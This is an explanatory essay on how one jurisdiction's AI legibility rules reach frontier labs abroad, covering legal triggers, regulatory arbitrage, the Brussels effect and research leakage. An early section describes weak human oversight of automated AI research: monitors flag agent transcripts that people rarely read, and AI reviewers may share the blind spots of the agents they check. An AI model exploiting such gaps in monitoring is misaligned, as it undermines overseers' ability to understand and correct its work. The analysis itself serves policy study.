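# Regulatory arbitrage and the international reach of one jurisdiction's AI legibility rules

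## Legibility mandates and the ways a law can reach research

Developing an AI model produces a lot of information, including training data, code, test results, abandoned experiments and decisions about what to try next. Legibility is the degree to which people can understand and trace how this work led to an AI system, from its design through its training to later changes. A legibility mandate is a legal duty to produce or keep records, such as documentation, logs and risk reports, that make an AI system or its development understandable. Such duties are recent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and adds that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

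Each of those jurisdictions legislates alone. But the companies, especially the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable general AI models), have offices, computers and customers in several places. A mandate can work only if some fact ties the lab to the jurisdiction that imposed it and the lab cannot easily undo that tie.

Three laws are central to this question. The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California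 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on developers whose models have a connection with New York. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

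### Records of a model and records of research

SB 53, for example, requires a record about a finished model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A reader of such a report learns what the model is for and how the developer judged its dangers, but little about how the developer arrived at the model.

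If a lab changed how it trains its models, a record about the research would instead list the experiments behind the change, the results that counted against it, the person or AI agent that proposed it, and the person who approved it and could explain why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes the "contribution" as a unit for this kind of record. It defines a contribution as a meaningful piece of research work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. One contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

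SB 53 comes closest to this. It requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover the risks of in-house activity, so a lab could comply fully without describing how any particular experiment led to a decision.

### Why the records matter more as AI does the research

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training or improving other AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the share was above 90% by November. It also cites an Anthropic figure that bears more directly on research,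 the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the result.

When people did the research, an investigator could often fill a gap in the records by asking the team. That works less well if the team never followed the work in detail. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at debugging. Human review has also decreased. Automated monitors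 at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the flagging rate that human reviewers see at most 0.0001% of agent activity on the company's most-used internal platform.

Automation could also make research easier to trace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that AI systems generate logs, written chains of reasoning and other intermediate outputs that human researchers never leave behind, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously in a way no employee would accept. The raw material for a mandate therefore already exists, but there is too much of it for people to read. When OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, they generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), which Pistillo and colleagues equate to some 3,500 to 4,500 years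 of full-time reading for one person. Other AI systems can do the reading, but they may share the blind spots of the agents they check. Stored logs make legibility possible, but whether people understand the research depends on how the logs are used.

Outsiders have even less information. Labs' published model reports cover individual models at release, and Pistillo and colleagues describe labs' disclosures about automating their research as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own metrics. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

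### What legibility costs

The legibility tax is the time, money and speed that a developer loses by keeping its work understandable to people. Speed is the part that automation makes expensive, for a reason that Pistillo and colleagues trace to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. Let *h* be the share of a job's original duration that still needs a person, and let machines do the remainder *s* times faster than before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

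1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

However large *s* becomes, the factor can never exceed 1/*h*. For example, a hypothetical lab where people do 5% of the work can go at most 20 times faster. If a mandate adds enough human reading and approval to raise that share to 10%, the limit drops to 10 times. The same extra hours would barely slow a lab where people still did all the work.

The labs' own accounts are consistent with this. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's report that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Not all of that waiting is for review, and some of it may just be because a person is away from their desk, so the figure does not directly measure the tax. It does show how much time a lab might hope to recover by removing people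 from the process.

How much a legibility law slows research depends on what it requires. Storing logs automatically barely slows it. A transparency report takes staff time once per release. A rule that a person must understand every change before it goes ahead would slow research directly, because each change would have to wait until someone understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose an intermediate requirement, an oral examination in which the people responsible for a contribution explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance. If they cannot, development of that contribution stops. Bodkin and colleagues expect modest overhead because the auditors examine only a sample. The closer a mandate comes to requiring human understanding, the more a lab gains by escaping it.

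### Four triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes a law apply. Four matter here, and a single law may use several.

A law can apply because a product is sold to buyers in its territory, wherever the seller is. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing on the market means first making a system or model available there. The Act also covers "putting into service", which means supplying an AI system for first use to a user, or for the provider's own use, in the EU. This requires no outside customer, so it matters for research that a lab keeps to itself.

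A law can apply to a company through establishment, meaning that the company has a seat or an office in the territory. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are established or located in the EU.

**Conduct on the territory.** A rule of this kind applies only to work done in the jurisdiction that made it. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The words "in part" widen its reach considerably, since a lab can split a single project among many sites.

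A law can apply to a company because its work has effects in the territory or its output is used there, even if the company and its machines are elsewhere. The EU's AI Act covers providers and deployers in other countries when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". The law firm Freshfields treats this provision, along with the rules on sale, as part of the Act's extraterritorial scope.

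Laws that apply through sale or effects depend on something leaving the lab, so they can miss research that stays inside it. Laws that apply because of where a developer is established or where it does the work can cover internal research, but only within the jurisdiction's borders. SB 53 is harder to classify because its definitions are based on computing power (more than 10^26 operations to train a model) and revenue, and don't mention location. How much of a connection with California a developer needs is therefore a matter of interpretation.

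### An example lab

The test case is an invented company, Calder. It is headquartered in California and has staff in Dublin, data centres in Texas and in the Gulf, and customers in the EU. AI agents are designing its next model, which nobody outside the company has used yet.

| Fact about Calder | Trigger it could meet | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California | Establishment; also conduct, if people direct the research from there | How SB 53 applies to work that Calder does in other states or countries |
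| Staff in Dublin | Establishment in the EU; also conduct, if they do research | Whether a sales team counts for as much as a research team |
| Computing centres in Texas and the Gulf | Conduct | Whether development happens where the chips run or where the people in charge sit |
| Customers in the EU | Sale; also effects, since customers use the output there | Whether duties attached to the model on sale extend to the work on its successor |
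| AI agents designing the next model | Conduct, wherever they run; possibly effects, if the Dublin staff use their results | Whether this is "putting into service" for own use, or research that the AI Act excludes |

New York is not on the list, but the RAISE Act might still apply. If New Yorkers can use Calder's current model, the company has arguably deployed it partly in New York.

Research done by AI agents is hard to assign to one place. An engineer in Dublin might set the agents a goal, the computation might run in Texas until the Gulf site has spare capacity, and a manager in California might approve the outcome. A law that applies where research happens would have several candidate locations, with no product on sale in any of them.

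### How a rule loses its hold

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to carry out an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply. Calder could try it in three ways.

A company could move some of its operations to limit which laws reach it. Relocating its headquarters weakens the establishment trigger in California, and closing its Dublin office does the same in the EU. Shifting computation from Texas to the Gulf takes some of its conduct out of the United States. None of this affects the sale trigger, because a company that moves to the Gulf but keeps selling to Europeans is still placing its model on the EU market.

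Calder could stay where it is and keep its product off the EU market. The sale trigger would then not apply, although the effects trigger might if a customer elsewhere used Calder's system to produce output for use in the EU. Calder would also lose the revenue from EU sales. If that loss is too large, it may decide to follow the EU rule everywhere, which is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU.

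Calder could also keep the work in-house. Internal deployment means using an AI model or system only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that current rules take their assumptions from product regulation, where a product is developed, then deployed, and obligations begin when it enters the market. A released model also attracts users, journalists and outside researchers who notice when something is wrong, whereas a regulator may not even know that an internal model exists. This route requires no move and no lost sales. Calder could run its agents for a year, sell Europeans only the model those agents designed, and hand over complete records of that model while leaving the research behind it undocumented. It is disputed whether the law permits this, and the answer differs between jurisdictions, since SB 53 and the RAISE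 Act both expressly mention internal use.

Even without arbitrage, a mandate can come to cover a smaller share of the world's frontier research while binding the same labs. If Calder complies in full, a rival in a country with no such mandate avoids the tax and may pull ahead. Tighter enforcement against Calder does not correct this and may widen the gap. The danger is greater if research compounds. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect that an early advantage could become durable once models help to build their successors.

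## The view that a large market carries its rules abroad

EU law applies to any general-purpose model that Calder sells to Europeans, wherever Calder builds it. Some scholars and policymakers think applying the law based on where a model is sold is enough to change how companies behave everywhere. The argument comes from Anu Bradford, who named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and set out its conditions in *Exporting Standards* (2014).

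Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that foreign companies must meet the EU's rules to sell to EU customers, and few can afford to give those customers up. Once a company has changed its product for Europe, selling that version worldwide is often cheaper than making two. The EU rule then affects products sold in countries whose governments never adopted it. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. It extends an older observation about California, whose strict consumer and environmental standards spread to other US states because manufacturers preferred a single production process.

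The de jure Brussels effect happens when other governments copy an EU rule into their own law. Exporters that already follow the rule have a reason to lobby for this at home, since a domestic version would put the same costs on local competitors that don't export. In the 2021 interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford adds that EU rules are easy to copy because they are detailed and exist in many languages, which helps countries with small regulatory agencies.

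The difference matters for research records. If labs documented their research worldwide only for convenience, they could stop when it became inconvenient, and a rival with no EU customers would never have started. A second government that copied the law would bind that rival too and gain its own right to ask for the records.

Bradford argues that none of this is coercion, because companies adjust out of self-interest, even if reluctantly. Critics such as ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, disagree. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the effect "a form of coercion" and urges developing countries not to adopt EU-style AI rules wholesale.

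### The five conditions

According to Bradford, a jurisdiction must meet five conditions before its rules spread in this way.

A jurisdiction's rules spread abroad only if its market is large. The market's influence on a company depends on how much the company sells there compared with elsewhere, so the same market can influence one industry strongly and another hardly at all. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on US manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but EU car rules did influence Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many. Digital companies find Europe hard to give up. The EU takes about 30% of the world's imports of services, and Meta and Apple earn 22% and 24% of their revenue in Europe, according to *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), from the think tank Centre for European Reform. The paper adds that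 online services are especially exposed because serving one more user costs almost nothing. A social network that leaves Europe just loses its users there, whereas a manufacturer can ship its goods somewhere else.

That last point fits frontier AI less well. Every answer from a large model uses scarce computing power, so a lab that left Europe could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere.

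The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them, if necessary by shutting those companies out of the market. And it has to want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others, so only the strictest one can spread. The United States set the global norms in consumer and environmental regulation until the 1980s, when the EU became stricter and took over that role.

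The rule must also apply to something that cannot move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of the products they buy. Capital can move. A company can choose where to incorporate or list its shares, a shipping line can choose its flag, and traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by trading in another financial centre.

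The fifth condition is non-divisibility, meaning that a company cannot easily treat one market differently from another. The obstacle can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, US approval no longer mattered, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe and changed its practices globally. Often it is just cost, as when Dow Chemical chose to make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, including those it sold elsewhere. Companies can easily vary other things by market. Film distributors used region codes to sell different DVDs in different places, and a multinational can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

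The EU can regulate foreign companies that sell in Europe because it has a large market, regulatory capacity, strict rules and regulatory targets that can't move elsewhere. Those companies apply the same rule at home when the standard is non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical to follow different standards in different markets. Without non-divisibility, Bradford writes, the EU can get companies to comply with its standard but can't spread that standard abroad.

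### Research compared with consumers and capital

The theory therefore predicts that rules about what Europeans buy will spread well and that rules about mobile activities will not. Research seems closer to capital than to consumer sales, because a lab can run experiments in any data centre it can rent and assign them to staff in any office. A rule requiring records only of research done in the EU would work like EU labour law. Bradford notes that foreign companies follow EU labour rules for the people they employ in Europe and use lower standards elsewhere. Under the records rule, Calder would document the Dublin staff's research or assign them less of it.

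The outcome changes if the EU ties the duty to the sale. Bradford's best example is the EU's emissions trading scheme for airlines, which required permits for the whole of any flight that landed at or left a European airport. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, but the airline had to cover all of them. A legibility mandate could likewise require a lab that sells a model in the EU to hold records of the research behind it, wherever that research took place. The AI Act already ties its copyright duty to sale in this way. Such a rule would govern access to European customers, who do not move when the research does.

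The airline scheme also shows the political risk of this design. After the United States, China and others objected, the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

A duty tied to sale would also not cover in-house research with no link to a product on the EU market, such as any work by Calder's agents that never leads to a model for sale.

### The company's choice, with invented numbers

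Suppose Calder makes a profit of 12 from its EU customers, and the EU requires research records for models sold there. Documenting all its research would cost Calder 8, including the delay to its work. A separate, documented line of research for the EU would cost 3. Calder therefore splits its research, which leaves it with 9, compared with 4 if it documents everything and nothing if it leaves the EU.

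| Invented case | Document all research | Separate line for the EU | Leave the EU | Calder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU profit 12, all research 8, separate line 3 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 0 | Split |
| EU profit 12, all research 8, separate line 10 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| EU profit 12, all research 15, separate line 13 | 12 − 15 = −3 | 12 − 13 = −1 | 0 | Leave |

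Calder documents all its research only if that costs less than running a separate line for the EU and less than its EU profit. If it runs a separate line, the EU gets records of only a small part of its research. If it leaves the EU market, the EU gets no records and Europeans lose the product as well. A stricter rule can therefore backfire. The EU benefits here if splitting becomes more expensive while the cost of documenting everything stays the same.

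Rules on research records are also harder to export than product standards. A rule that slows research delays Calder's next model for all its customers, so the cost depends on its worldwide business, while the profit at stake is only European. Suppose a lab earned 22% of its profit in Europe, the same as Meta's share of revenue. It would leave the European market, or split its research, before accepting a rule that cut its worldwide profit by more than 22%. Automation makes this worse because, by Amdahl's law, any step the rule keeps slow takes up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the research speeds up.

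The model leaves out reputation. Bradford notes that some companies could divide their products by market but don't, because they want a single global brand or don't want to seem to care less about customers outside Europe. These motives are weak for research records, since customers never see the records. A user in Brazil can notice that Europeans have better privacy settings, but not that Calder keeps better notes on the experiments behind its European model.

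### What a lab can split

A frontier model comes from one very expensive training run, or a short series of them, and the lab serves the result worldwide. Making a second model for Europe would mean repeating much of that work. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this general problem "early forking", where a developer has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect that even large providers may find an EU-specific version of their infrastructure too expensive. Smaller companies that build on those providers' models are even less likely to make one.

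Keeping separate models running is also expensive. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, says that serving different models to different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power.

If the EU requires a record of how a lab trained a model, the lab writes the record once, and it describes the model that everyone uses. The lab can still restrict who reads the record. If the lab sends it only to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the model becomes legible only to EU regulators.

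Research logs are easier to split because research consists of many separate experiments. Calder could let its agents explore without keeping records for Europe. Once they found a good method, it could repeat the successful steps in a documented line and train the EU model from there. The EU would receive a complete account of the documented line but nothing about the failed experiments, the abandoned warnings or the reasons for choosing the method.

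Some records would probably spread anyway. In the 2022 Brookings essay *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, the policy researcher Alex Engler expects that a developer might keep performance logs for all its systems, because logging is useful to the company and easy to apply everywhere once built. He doubts that companies would do the same with human oversight and active quality management, which cost money for each system. Similarly, automated logging of research is cheap and might spread, while having people understand the work is expensive and would probably stay where the law requires it. A Brussels effect of this kind would produce large stores of logs around the world that few people had read.

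The EU could make splitting harder. Bradford discusses US farmers who could in principle grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other crops for Europe. In practice they would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping, and would have to stop pollen drifting between the two, so some grow only crops that the EU has approved. Knowledge is even harder to contain than pollen. An engineer who learns from an undocumented experiment that a method fails will not try it again in the documented line. If the EU required records of every result that a model depends on, Calder would have to keep two teams apart or document nearly everything. In the worked example, that would raise the cost of a separate line from 3 towards 10, but only if the EU could detect research that Calder had left out of its records.

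### Forecasts for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of it. The proposal's main duties covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU market. The duties they thought especially likely to spread included record-keeping, risk management, transparency and cybersecurity. They expected a weaker effect where markets are regional, as in credit scoring and government services. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules. They judged a rival "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not legislate more strictly than the EU.

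That last judgement has held for federal law, but California and New York have since passed their own rules for frontier developers. Slaughter and May also cite state laws on the transparency of AI content, and New York's rules on AI in recruitment, as signs that other jurisdictions are regulating the same issues as the EU.

Engler's forecast from the same year is more cautious and depends on how companies build their products. On a connected platform such as LinkedIn, the same algorithms use data from users everywhere, so a change made for Europe tends to apply worldwide. A developer that builds a separate hiring system for each client can follow the EU's rules only in the systems it builds for European clients. A notice telling website visitors that they are talking to a chatbot costs so little that companies will probably show it worldwide. Engler expects EU rules for AI in regulated products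 such as medical devices to have global influence, but also expects foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies to help shape them.

The two forecasts are more alike than they first appear. In both, the effect varies by product and some record-keeping could spread. But those records would cover how a particular high-risk system works and performs, not the research that leads to a new frontier model.

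Almada and Radu worked from the compromise text of the Act, which by then included duties for general-purpose models. They found that the EU has the market size and the capacity, but that its rules are stricter than other countries' only in some areas, including those for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Bans on particular uses would not spread, since a company can go on selling a banned system elsewhere. They also point out that companies can try to escape the rules through classification, since a provider of a system on the high-risk list can sometimes declare that it poses no high risk. A developer of a general-purpose model has much less room to do this, because whether the model carries systemic risk depends on a Commission decision or a fixed threshold, such as the computing power used in training.

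Their main argument is that the AI Act could spread and still do harm, which they call the Brussels side-effect. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law. Such laws treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, which works poorly for harms to rights that are hard to quantify. If other countries copy the Act, they copy this weakness too. Companies may also assume that meeting the technical standards is enough and neglect any value the standards leave out.

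Almada and Radu write about fundamental rights, but their reasoning also applies to legibility. A product safety law mostly requires information about a product. Countries that copied such a law would collect files on finished models, and their governments might believe they had dealt with AI development even though the research remained undocumented.

Two papers from 2025 give reasons to doubt that the EU's AI rules will repeat the success of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the privacy rules addressed well-understood problems, while AI brings deep uncertainty and the AI Act remains procedural and open-ended. Crum expects governments to try different approaches and borrow from each other, with the EU as one influence among several.

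In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (November 2025), Mok points to politics. The United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own language models and control over their own data. If Mok is right, non-divisibility is also weaker, because a company that already builds separate versions for several governments can add a European one more cheaply.

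### What companies have done

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Meta called the Code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI accused the EU of "overreach".

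Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the EU code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Slaughter and May note that, under its own terms, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that companies feel pressure to sign from the AI Office and from competitors that already have. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the Code.

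These signatures are good evidence that the EU market matters to frontier labs, but weaker evidence of a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, since a company can sign the Code for its European business and act differently elsewhere. Meta's refusal also has limited significance, because the Act still applies when Meta puts a model on the EU market. The company only has to prove its compliance in another way.

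The Act excuses developers from some documentation if they release a model under a genuinely open licence, which gives Meta an option besides moving or leaving. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The choice affects which documents Meta owes, although the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

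Companies have also withheld products from Europeans. By January 2025, according to the Centre for European Reform, Apple had decided not to offer its AI services to EU consumers, and Meta had delayed its social network Threads because of EU limits on using data from Instagram. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI's services in Italy were suspended. Some companies have instead offered a different version of a product in Europe. Microsoft made European versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Meta offered only its European users paid subscriptions as an alternative to targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

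Most of these cases arose under competition and privacy law, so they are better evidence of what companies are willing to do than of how they respond to the AI Act. The Centre also observes that, until recently, many companies that threatened to leave or hold products back had changed their minds. It suggests that companies keep a change inside the EU when it annoys users or brings them no benefit. Research records would neither please nor annoy users, so the cost of following separate practices inside and outside the EU matters most for them.

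The clearest example of a worldwide change under the AI Act is Anthropic's text watermark. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic added a watermark to its models worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the Act. The watermark slightly affects which words the model chooses, and it angered some users. Slaughter and May add that Anthropic may simply have wanted to avoid the extra computing needed to serve different models in different regions. That would still be a Brussels effect, since Bradford's theory predicts that companies will standardise when separate versions are too expensive. But the watermark is a feature of a product Anthropic sells, and it doesn't show how Anthropic did the research.

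Slaughter and May's overall verdict in September 2026 was "mixed". South Korea has enacted a law that shares the EU's tiered approach to risk and its transparency duties, and Brazil has proposed one. The US federal government, the UK and China have taken a lighter approach. Slaughter and May add that much of the global debate has moved to the cyber risks of frontier models and agents, and to how governments should regulate artificial general intelligence if it arrives, neither of which is a direct focus of the Act.

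### The 2026 postponement and US pressure

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August, as part of a simplification package called the AI Omnibus. One of the postponed duties, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The delay was partly because companies lacked the technical standards and guidance they needed to comply. Slaughter and May found that the standards were still missing in September 2026, and that the EU had dropped a plan to tie the new deadline to their completion.

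This is a problem with regulatory capacity. The EU passed a strict law before it could tell companies in enough detail how to follow it. The delay also means that nobody can yet check Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about record-keeping in high-risk systems, because the EU doesn't yet require companies to keep those records.

The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier labs, became enforceable on schedule on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The EU's capacity to apply these rules is now being tested in practice.

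US pressure on the EU tests another part of the theory, Bradford's 2014 argument that foreign governments could do little about the EU's influence and that any limits would probably come from within the EU. Bertuzzi reported that when the Commission published the first signatures to the Code in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. That same month Crum wrote that US pressure, together with similar complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The later postponement partly supports Bradford, since EU institutions made the decision and many of the complaints were European. But American and European pressure pushed in the same direction, and the missing standards gave the EU its own reason to delay, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

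Pressure also changes the choice a company faces. The worked example assumed that the EU would enforce its rule. If Calder thinks the Commission will avoid a dispute with Washington, it has a fourth option, which is to keep selling in the EU and ignore the rule. With an expected fine of 2, it would keep 10 of its profit of 12, more than it could earn by documenting all its research or running a separate line. A large market gives the EU influence only if companies believe that breaking its rules could lead to a large fine or the loss of access to that market.

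US federal policy now offers companies a lighter model of regulation. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, September 2026) contrasts it with the EU's. Slaughter and May describe a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models before release. They think third-party testing of this kind could have greater force than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to the developers. The Act could then become secondary to rules made elsewhere.

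The EU no longer relies on the market alone to spread its rules. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will turn to negotiation where its market does not carry its rules far enough.

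## The view that research will go where the rules are lighter

Research can move much more easily than European consumers can, so many people in industry and government expect almost the opposite of a Brussels effect. They think a jurisdiction that slows research will end up with less of it, while the same research continues elsewhere without the records. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that developers who find audits or compliance too burdensome in one place may move their work somewhere with fewer restrictions rather than stop innovating.

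### Why research is easy to move

A steelmaker that moves abroad to escape pollution rules has to build a new plant and ship the steel back to its customers, while a lab that runs an experiment abroad only has to bring back the result, which may be a few lines of code or a note that a training method worked. Calder could test an idea in the Gulf and use the result in California the same day.

Automation removes another obstacle to moving research abroad. Human scientists have homes and families and need visas, so moving a research team is slow and some of the team will refuse to go. AI agents can run wherever there are suitable chips.

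The slowdown from the legibility tax can also compound when models help to build their successors. Suppose an untaxed rival doubles its research capability every five months, while record-keeping means Calder takes six. After 30 months the rival has doubled six times and Calder five. If they started level, the rival is now twice as capable (64 times its starting point, against 32 for Calder). This assumes that neither lab learns from the other.

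The pressure exists even without compounding. Bengio and colleagues note that a company risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing. Governments face a similar choice if they believe other countries are not taking comparable safety measures.

### Relocation, displacement and leakage

A legibility mandate can push research away through relocation, where the regulated lab moves its own work, or through displacement, where the regulated lab does less and labs that never had to follow the rule do more. Bengio and colleagues define regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules, which leaves out displacement.

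Economists who study climate policy measure the combined effect as leakage, the activity gained elsewhere divided by the activity lost at home. Suppose a mandate cuts Calder's home research from 100 units a year to 80. Calder moves 5 of the lost units to the Gulf, its foreign rivals gain 7, and the other 8 don't happen anywhere. Leakage is (5 + 7) / 20, or 60%.

| Invented case | Calder at home | Calder abroad | Rivals | Leakage | Share of all research with records |
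|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | 0% |
| Some research moves, some disappears | 80 | 5 | 107 | 60% | 42% |
| Calder moves everything it loses at home | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 40% |
| Rivals gain everything Calder loses | 80 | 0 | 120 | 100% | 40% |
| Rivals gain most of Calder's research | 20 | 0 | 180 | 100% | 10% |

A legibility mandate with 100% leakage can still produce records of 80 units of research that had none before, whereas a climate policy with 100% leakage does not reduce the total damage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is equally harmful wherever a factory emits it. For a legibility mandate, how much research leaves, and which research, matters more than the leakage rate. If the 20 units that leave include Calder's most dangerous experiments, a documented share of 40% overstates what the mandate has achieved.

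Relocation and displacement also need different remedies. If Calder has moved the work, a duty tied to sale could still cover it. If rivals have grown by displacing Calder, the same duty would only raise Calder's costs further, unless that duty or a similar law abroad also applied to the rivals.

### Who gives the warning

In early 2025 the UK consulted on transparency rules and a plan to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) asks for a broader exception with no opt-out. It predicts that AI researchers would probably leave the UK under the government's plan, and that expensive compliance would encourage developers to train their models elsewhere. It adds that if the UK demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries, developers would be "likely to deprioritize the market". That last warning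 is the most relevant to legibility rules, but it concerns where companies sell, not where they do research.

The phrase "regulatory arbitrage" comes from advice that OpenAI (2025) gave the US government in March of that year. OpenAI argued that US state AI laws create arbitrage that benefits China, because the laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This account describes displacement, since no one relocates. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example.

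OpenUK (2025), which represents the open technology industry, made both arguments in its response to the UK consultation. It warned that talent could leave the country and that developers elsewhere could use UK content whatever the UK's rules were.

The UK government partly agreed with this view. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it expects most training to happen in the jurisdictions with the most permissive copyright rules, although other factors matter. It also calls the evidence on how copyright affects AI development in the UK "limited and uncertain". The threat of relocation was only one reason the government no longer prefers the opt-out plan. Most of the 11,520 consultation responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, many of whom thought the plan gave developers too much.

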